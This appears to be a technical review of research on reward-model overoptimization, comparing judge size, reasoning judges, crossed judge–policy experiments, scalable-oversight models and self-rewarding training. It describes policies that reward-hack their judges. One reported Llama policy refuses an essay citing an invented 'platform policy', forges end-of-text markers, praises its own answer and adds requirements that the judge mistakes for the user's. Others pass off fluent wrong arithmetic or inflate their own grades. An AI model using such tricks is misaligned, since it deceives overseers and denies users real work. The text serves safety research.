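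These coefficients are invented, and they overstate how easy it is to improve a judge. The fitted coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with the judge's parameter count, so each doubling of the judge's size changed them by about the same small amount. Halving β could therefore require a judge many times larger. Nobody has tested the curve anywhere near 24 million samples.

Larger judges led to higher peak reference scores with both methods of optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to outputs that differ from those the judge learned from, and they interpret its decline with judge size as a smooth improvement in robustness. More labels also helped, but judges of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty did not raise the policy's reference score at a given divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping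 training early.

### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

The parity claim suggests that a judge should fail sooner against a more capable policy. Gao and colleagues tested this by optimizing policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. But for both policies, the reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the reference score was almost the same.

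Gao and colleagues saw similar results with a judge of 3 billion parameters, which was larger than one policy and smaller than the other. Having a policy larger than the judge does not seem to have had any special effect. If that holds generally, the judge's quality and how hard the policy optimizes against it matter more than how the two models compare. This is limited evidence, though, because only two policy sizes were tested and both policies were weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were powerful enough to actively manipulate a judge, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

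### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The gain is limited by the smaller of K, the allowed KL divergence, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence doesn't increase the gain and risks overoptimization, so K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, where KL is roughly log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons support about ten times as many samples. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40%, if all the comparisons are relevant to the question.

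The proof uses a simple model in which the quality of each response is independent of every other's, so the judge learns nothing about responses that nobody compared. Real judges do generalize, but when Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, it still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A value judge would face the same slow returns, and its labels would cost far more if each one required people to deliberate at length.

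### Judges that reason before scoring

Gao and colleagues' judges gave a score without explaining it. Many newer judges write out their reasoning before scoring, which usually makes them more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning also makes a judge harder to exploit.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, as the reference judge. It scored outputs from 0 to 9 on how well they carried out a user's instruction. About 164,000 of these scores were used to train judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges were trained to give only a score, while others were first trained to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, a process called distillation, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Three policies,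 Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Every judge that did not reason failed. Most policies trained against these judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while their reference scores collapsed. With larger judges, reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later, as in the 2022 experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge failed against policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalty strengths with this judge and the Llama policy, and none prevented the collapse.

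With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the usual standard of these experiments, the judges resisted exploitation, and one of them was only half the size of the Llama policy.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy refused, writing that "platform policy" did not allow it to write essays. It then printed a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, a note that the response had correctly refused the task, and an invented policy that banned essays, advice on habits and texts of 350 words.

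The reference judge gave the essay refusal a 9, even though it had been instructed to check for content designed to win a high score and to treat such outputs as very poor. In its reasoning, it accepted the invented policy as real and concluded that the output contained nothing adversarial. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, once to describe this trick, but the judge still missed it.

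The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline system. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. This second policy inserted false end-of-text markers, praised its own answer and added requirements to the user's request that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own.

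The Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. They used only GPT-4.1 as the judge, although Arena-Hard can also use Gemini 2.5, so the trick may depend on a weakness that OpenAI's models share.

Even so, an 8-billion-parameter policy fooled two far stronger judges without training against either. Greater capability did not protect them, just as it had not protected the Go program KataGo. The policy probably found the trick because its own judge had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and copied a blind spot with it. A judge trained on people's explanations of their value judgments could copy those people's blind spots in the same way.

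The result also changes how to read every experiment of this kind, because an error that both judges make can raise both scores. Some of the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves could come from shared errors like the pothole answer. Experiments with a reference judge therefore probably understate exploitation, especially when the weaker judge is a close copy of the reference.

The refusals were obviously bad, so people reviewing a sample of outputs would have caught this exploit. Such review may be less reliable for questions of value. Readers would quickly notice a draft that refused to discuss the estate because of a made-up ban on family advice, but a draft based on a subtly unfair principle might persuade the judge, the reference judge and a human reader.

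### Why test scores predict training poorly

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of outputs. Liu and colleagues did this too. They measured how well each judge's scores agreed with the reference judge's, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement with reference | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reference scores collapsed |
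| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Reference scores collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Policies exploited the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High reference scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High reference scores |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet only one of them produced policies with high reference scores. Reasoning did not always help either. A distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge that reasoned did better than one that did not, but the reference scores of policies trained against it still declined. An 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason in about 43 tokens instead of 980 was also easier to exploit.

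Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied the problem in mathematics, where they could check the answers. They measured how far the scores of 14 existing reward models departed from true quality under best-of-n. For each model, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the scores and to true quality, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-quality curve. This measure predicted well how policies trained against each reward model would perform, but it took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they looked for a test that needed less computation and would predict the measure.

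One popular design for testing reward models pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. Scores on this test explained at most about 3% of the variation in overoptimization for either policy studied. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, against 407 when GPT-4o rewrote them step by step, and GPT-4's wrong solutions also tended to be wordy. A reward model could therefore pass by relying on length or style. The best design used three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models and gave credit only if every correct solution scored above every wrong one. Scores on that test explained 94% of the variation for one policy and 84% for the other.

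Kim and colleagues warn that the tests that best predicted overoptimization under best-of-n were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. A developer who tuned a test to match one method of optimization could end up with one that is not useful for much else.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also found that the method of optimization mattered. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, they built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the reference for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Some reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of very different quality. For reinforcement learning, the most informative tests compared excellent responses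 with middling ones, presumably because a well-trained policy no longer writes many bad ones.

Fixed tests still have some predictive value. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and their results when used for best-of-n. But best-of-n is a milder form of optimization than training, and a high benchmark score is weaker evidence of how well a judge will resist exploitation in a long training run.

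### A conflicting result from creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the design to short stories, which are closer to questions of value than mathematics is. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on Reddit votes on stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new story pairs. They then trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the reference judge's verdicts, and trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against those smaller judges.

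Judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size than judges that only gave an answer, but they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 with the reasoning judge and then fell to 501. With the answer-only judge, it peaked at 961. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than more accurate, fully trained ones.

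Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Raychev and colleagues used reinforcement learning alone, and their reference judge gave no reasoning to imitate. Liu and colleagues' judges also failed when they learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Reasoning may therefore have raised reference scores only when the judge learned it by imitating the reference, which is also how a judge would pick up the reference's mistakes.

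For judges that gave only an answer, scaling up kept helping even after the judge was larger than the 4-billion-parameter policy. This fits the smooth improvement in the 2022 curves and again suggests there is no threshold where judge and policy are equal in size. However, all the ratings come from one model that imitates Reddit votes, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive.

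### Stopping early and asking again

If quality rises before it falls, developers can stop near the peak, collect new labels on what the policy now writes, and update the judge. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh judge for each, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

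R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing the judge, so that k judges are used in succession, adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the gain is about 1.4 with one judge and about 3.2 with four. The formula must fail for very large k, because the gain it predicts grows without limit. Refreshing the judge also leaves α unchanged, so fresh labels do not remove the loss from ordinary random errors.

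In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested judges that started as copies of the policy on two tasks without answer keys. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. They first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find the largest gain available, then measured how much of that gain a policy could achieve with far fewer expert labels.

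Without any updates to the judge, the policies began to overoptimize within a few hundred steps. Even when Ye and Benton stopped training at the best point, the policies achieved only 8% of the available gain for stories and 39% for experiment plans. Rewriting the judge's prompt using the expert's comments brought both to about 35%, which was no improvement for the plans. When Ye and Benton instead retrained the judge on the expert's written evaluations, the story policy achieved all of the gain with a third of the labels, or about 80% with a twentieth, and the planning policy achieved all of it with a tenth.

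When the judge learned only the expert's numerical scores, without the written evaluations, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps of every update. Overoptimization was hard to reverse, so in the experiments with rewritten prompts, Ye and Benton had the expert score 100 outputs every 50 steps to see whether quality had begun to fall.

This would suit a value judge, since a group of people could deliberate carefully about a few hundred drafts but not a few hundred thousand. However, the "expert" in these experiments was a language model, and full success meant matching a policy trained on that model's scores. Such a policy could itself have learned to score well without writing better. When Ye and Benton trained on the expert's scores for too long, the policy's outputs became repetitive, and the researchers had to choose by hand when to stop.

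## Experiments that vary the strength of judge and policy separately

In the experiments with a reference judge, larger judges usually resisted exploitation for longer. Two hypotheses could explain this. The gap hypothesis is that exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability is above or below the policy's. The judge-quality hypothesis is that it depends on how good the judge is, regardless of which policy is trained against it.

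The difference matters to a developer who replaces both models every year. If the gap hypothesis is right, a judge that keeps pace with the policy is about as safe each year as the year before, and the parity claim at least rests on the right comparison. If the judge-quality hypothesis is right, equality has no special importance, because a weak judge could fail badly against an equally weak policy while a strong judge could resist exploitation by an equally strong one.

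### Why changing one model is not enough

If a developer replaces the judge with a stronger one and exploitation falls, the cause could be the judge's higher quality or its greater strength relative to the policy. Replacing only the policy keeps the judge's quality fixed, but the new policy may learn at a different speed or make different mistakes, and either could change the outcome. Separating the two explanations requires a crossed design, in which several policies each train against several judges, so that some pairs have similar capability gaps but different judges.

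Most of the evidence comes from experiments that change only the judge or only the policy. Kenton and colleagues state the gap hypothesis directly, writing that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In their experiments, a weakened judge did fail faster, but the policy stayed the same, so the gap and the judge's quality changed together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares two judges that check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. The policy's quality peaked at step 200 under the weaker judge but was still improving at the end of training under the stronger one. Even the stronger judge, however, had begun to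 give credit for some criteria that the panel rejected.

Studies that change only the policy have produced conflicting results. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a reference-free judge correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This fits the gap hypothesis, though no model was being trained against the judge. *SpecBench* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It gives coding agents visible tests to satisfy, then runs their programs on hidden tests. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models' programs did better on the hidden ones, so their visible scores overstated their quality less. Every model still scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

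These results are compatible, because a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes but subtler ones. *SpecBench* uses fixed tests, so it mostly shows the drop in the number of mistakes. Subtlety may matter more with a value judge, which has to recognize a subtle mistake without a test that exposes it.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

The gap hypothesis has a mathematical model behind it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They give each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for its skill in each role. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the guard wins with probability

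p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance, and an opponent 400 points ahead cuts this to about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general ability, for which they use a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line once it can, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. On the rising part, one can write

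E_G = a + m·g_G and E_H = b + k·g_H,

where g_G and g_H are the two models' general abilities, m and k say how much each role gains from ability, and a and b are constants. The guard's chance of winning then depends on

E_H − E_G = (b − a) + k·g_H − m·g_G.

Only the gap g_H − g_G matters if k equals m, as in the gap hypothesis, and only the guard's ability matters if k is zero, as in the judge-quality hypothesis. The model allows both, so choosing between them requires data for each kind of oversight.

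In debate, where two AI debaters argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner, the data look more like the case where k is zero. On the TruthfulQA question set, judges improved with general ability but debaters did not. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither role improved much. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 points above the first trusted overseer, if trusted models are allowed to oversee stronger ones in several steps. The formula would have given 9% if judging and debating skill had started equal and risen point for point with general ability.

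Debate may be a special case, because two equally able debaters can cancel each other out, while a policy that writes advice for a value judge has no opponent to point out its mistakes. The debaters also had no training against the judge, so the ratings show only how persuasive models are without it.

### Twelve pairings on one task

Wang ran a crossed experiment with training, using two Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems. Wang then trained the smaller policy against seven judges and the larger one against five. In eleven of the twelve pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty.

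To measure how far a policy fooled its judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold before training, at the level where the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. If FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at the start and FPR is its later rate, the fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

This measure is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start and 1 if it accepts them all. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% later, which gives a score of about 0.81. The measure separates the errors that training added from those the judge already made.

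The table orders the pairings by the judge's AUC on the policy's answers before training. "Late" means steps 101 to 150. The last column gives the typical number of steps before h reached 0.5.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → late | Late h | Steps to h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 90 |
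| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 26 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 37 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 39 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 19 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 30 |
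| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 21 |

The figure of 192 steps is an estimate, because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before h reached 0.5.

The last row comes closest to directly testing the parity claim, since the policy and judge were the same size and solved the problems equally well. The judge ended up accepting 98% of wrong answers. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which had about 15 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, came to accept nearly half of that policy's wrong answers.

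The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge could surely have done the addition if asked, but Wang had it answer Yes or No without any working, so it may never have checked the sum.

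### Training that did not teach mathematics

No pairing raised the policy's average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any point, about the size of the measurement's random error. Accuracy fell sharply under weak judges. The smaller policy dropped from 33% to 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and to 2% with the smallest OLMo judge. The share of held-out answers that the judge approved rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, approval of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

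Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward to test whether these policies could learn more mathematics in such a short run. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its failure to improve in the earlier runs. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress is weak evidence about the judges. The collapse under weak judges is stronger evidence, because the smaller policy's accuracy did not collapse when the true answers supplied the reward.

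Accuracy on the training problems did rise in eleven of the twelve pairings, sometimes from 23% to 47%. The rise was a sign of neither exploitation nor new ability, though a developer could easily have mistaken it for learning. During training the policy picks its words partly at random, so it makes mistakes it would avoid by always choosing the most probable next word. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, training had mostly made the policy's choices less random, and its accuracy when it always chose the most probable word hardly changed. The same thing happened early in training on true answers.

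### Which hypothesis fits better

Before training any policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the gap hypothesis makes a clear prediction. One compares the smaller policy trained against the 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead over its policy, both in parameters and by Wang's measure, which compares the judge's AUC with the policy's solving accuracy (2.40 against 1.49). Under the gap hypothesis, it should have resisted exploitation at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge. Instead, the smaller policy reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the larger one and ended up fooling its judge to a much greater degree.

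The threshold of 0.5 exaggerates this difference a little, because it is just above the level at which h settled for the 7-billion-parameter judge. At a threshold of 0.3, the ratio was 2.6. Differences in how fast the policies changed at each step don't fully explain the gap, because in the runs where Wang measured KL divergence, the smaller policy had moved only 5 to 7 nats when h reached 0.3, compared with 14 to 16 for the larger one. In the other comparison, between pairs with smaller judges, the judge with the larger lead also failed about 1.9 times sooner.

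Across all twelve pairings, better judges tended to be fooled less. The rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the late value of h was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead and h was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither AUC nor lead was clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation.

This favors the judge-quality hypothesis but does not establish it. Wang measures the lead as the judge's AUC, in log-odds, minus a constant for each policy. Because there are only two policies, and so only two constants, the lead and the AUC mostly rise and fall together. Wang could not formally separate them for either the depth or the speed of exploitation. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true intervals are wider than the published ones.

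Changing the policy while keeping the same judge had no consistent effect. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached h = 0.5 about twice as fast as the smaller one, but the two reached h = 0.3 at about the same time. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy was slower to reach h = 0.3. After Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread, both policies had fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge to the same extent. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more. Wang notes that Raychev and colleagues, who varied both models in their work on short stories, found that the size of the reward model mattered most.

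The gap hypothesis would predict an especially quick failure in the one pairing where the judge was smaller than the policy. But that judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, failed no sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter judge did against the same policy. The pairing hardly tests what happens when the policy is far more capable, though, because the small judge came from a newer model family and solved almost as many problems as the policy. Results from two small policies also can't rule out a capability threshold above which exploitation starts suddenly. Wang cites a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more and sometimes began to do so abruptly.

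### What a developer could measure in advance

Larger judges did better within each family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Against the smaller policy, h settled at 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The OLMo judge did no better than a Llama judge less than half its size.

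AUC was more useful but also imperfect. The small Qwen3 judge and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the larger policy's answers, yet the policy exploited the Qwen3 judge sooner and to a greater extent. Wang also looked for a better predictor and fixed its formula before testing it on three new judges. AUC put all three in the right order and the new formula misplaced one, but a random order would be correct one time in six. Huang and colleagues, whom Wang cites, found that policies still exploited more accurate mathematical judges, especially those trained further for the task. AUC may therefore be informative only about general models prompted to act as judges.

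Developers of a value judge could only estimate its AUC from human ratings, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that the judge will resist exploitation. The best judge in these experiments ranked a correct answer above a wrong one almost nine times in ten before training began.

All the models were tiny by current standards, and the judges answered in a single word. A capable judge that works through each answer might do much better, although an 8-billion-parameter policy had deceived far stronger judges that it never trained against. Even for larger models and more careful judges, knowing how much stronger a judge is than the policy is probably a poor substitute for knowing how often the judge is wrong about that policy's answers.

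### Changing the optimizer instead of the judge

Both hypotheses leave out how the developer trains the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the judge and the policy the same and changed the training algorithm.

Their idea is that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the judge's score. Suppose a draft about the estate scores 0.9 only because an odd arrangement of brackets confuses the judge. If the policy changes slightly and the brackets move, the score drops. The score of good advice should change less, since the advice is still good when slightly reworded. So if two similar drafts get very different scores, the judge is probably wrong about at least one of them.

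The gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises the average score fastest, and its length says how steep the rise is. Gradient regularization penalizes steepness. If J(φ) is the average score of a policy with parameters φ, training maximizes

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where ‖∇J(φ)‖ is the length of the gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, makes a tiny trial move along it and computes the gradient again. The difference shows how the slope is changing, and the algorithm uses it to steer towards flatter regions.

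Ackermann and colleagues prove a link between flat regions and accurate scores, but the proof assumes continuous outputs, and text is discrete. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments. In one set, they trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
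|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Answer key, no penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 |

In the right-hand column, the judge and policy are again the same size. Without a penalty, training against the judge left the policy almost unable to give correct answers. With gradient regularization, the same policy trained against the same judge scored within about five points of what training on the answer key achieved. Each figure in that column seems to come from a single run, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

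Gradient regularization could also make up for a weaker judge. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller policy against judges of different strengths, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with regularization led to about the same accuracy as a 4-billion-parameter judge without it. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so using a smaller judge offset the extra computation that regularization required. A developer who cannot get a better judge may therefore still be able to reduce exploitation.

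The judge in these experiments was given the correct answer, which a value judge never has, and this probably affected the kind of exploit the policy found. The policy could hardly get a wrong number accepted, so it confused the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags, which are the kind of fragile trick the penalty discourages. Wang's judges had no answer to compare with, and the policies wrote plausible solutions instead. Nobody has tested gradient regularization against that kind of exploit.

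Ackermann and colleagues also tested gradient regularization on open-ended instructions, which are closer to a value judge's work. They trained reward models on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences and had the same model compare the policies' answers with reference answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. Across three reward models of the same size, gradient regularization's advantage over a KL penalty was clearest with the least accurate one. But GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences and the evaluations, so any bias it has would raise both the reward and the win rate.

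They also warn that the method may favor regions that are flat but wrong, which could encourage exploitation, though they did not see this happen. A value judge that overrates a confident tone might create such a region, because it would overrate thousands of differently worded drafts about the estate, and a small change to any one draft would leave that draft's score high.

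## One model as both policy and judge

When a model trains on its own verdicts, the policy and the judge have the same parameters and skills. The judge is therefore as capable as the policy, but it also has the same blind spots. If the model has learned a false rule about inheritance, it may use the rule in an answer and then approve that answer when it acts as judge.

### Self-rewarding training

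Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced a method that uses one model as both policy and judge. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each out of five. They then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in a pair more probable relative to the worse one.

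After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. It also agreed with people slightly more often about which of two responses was better (81.7%, up from 78.7%), so its judging seemed to improve along with its answers. But its responses had more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking could occur in their setup. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor called Meta-Rewarding, which also trains the model's judging, because a judge that stops improving limits the feedback and leads to reward hacking.

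Training a model as a judge is risky if it is rewarded for giving high grades. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had two models each complete a task and then grade their own work, and used the grade as the reward for both steps. The easiest way for a model to increase its reward was to give itself a higher grade. On one-sentence news summaries, a Llama model's grades rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 when the quality measure was used as the reward. Grades were inflated much less when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. This suggests inflation could be a serious problem for value judgments, which are at least as ambiguous as summaries. However, the quality measure counted word overlap with a reference summary, so some good summaries probably scored low.

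Developers can avoid this failure by rewarding only the answers, not the grading. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. The reward depended on the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. But when they trained for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

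Showing the judge the true answer in 1% of its prompts largely prevented the collapse. Developers of a value judge might use the conclusions of people who had deliberated at length in place of the true answer.

### Approval without accuracy

Zhou found that a model's approval of its own answers can also rise without any period of real improvement. Qwen3 models answered GSM8K problems in a fixed format with their reasoning mode turned off. This kept the main 4-billion-parameter policy at about 20% accuracy, although it could solve 93% of the problems when it worked them out. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. DPO then trained the policy to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected.

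On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs. Accuracy against the hidden answer key barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20.

Zhou checked whether training had only made the judge more lenient, which could have happened because policy and judge were the same model. The original, untrained model judged wrong answers from before and after training on a smaller set of 128 problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%. The wrong answers from after training were mostly short, tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic.

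As a control, Zhou repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The gap between approval and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, which suggests that a policy that cannot reason in writing has little room to improve in so short a run. Rentschler and Roberts may have seen a long period of real learning first because their policy could raise its score by getting more answers right.

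### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The judge's pass rate is

p = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR.

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR).

The gap is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. FPR is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative, so

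p − a ≤ 1 − a.

Before training, a was 0.209, TPR was 0.964 and FPR was 0.651. The pass rate was therefore 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, and the gap was 0.507. In one run, training raised FPR to 0.906 and left a and TPR almost unchanged, so the gap grew to about 0.72, close to its maximum of 0.80.

This bound only restates the fact that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, so no experiment could falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments can show how close the gap comes to the bound. The table lists the bound for each policy, calculated from the policy's accuracy before training.

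| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, mathematics, written reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

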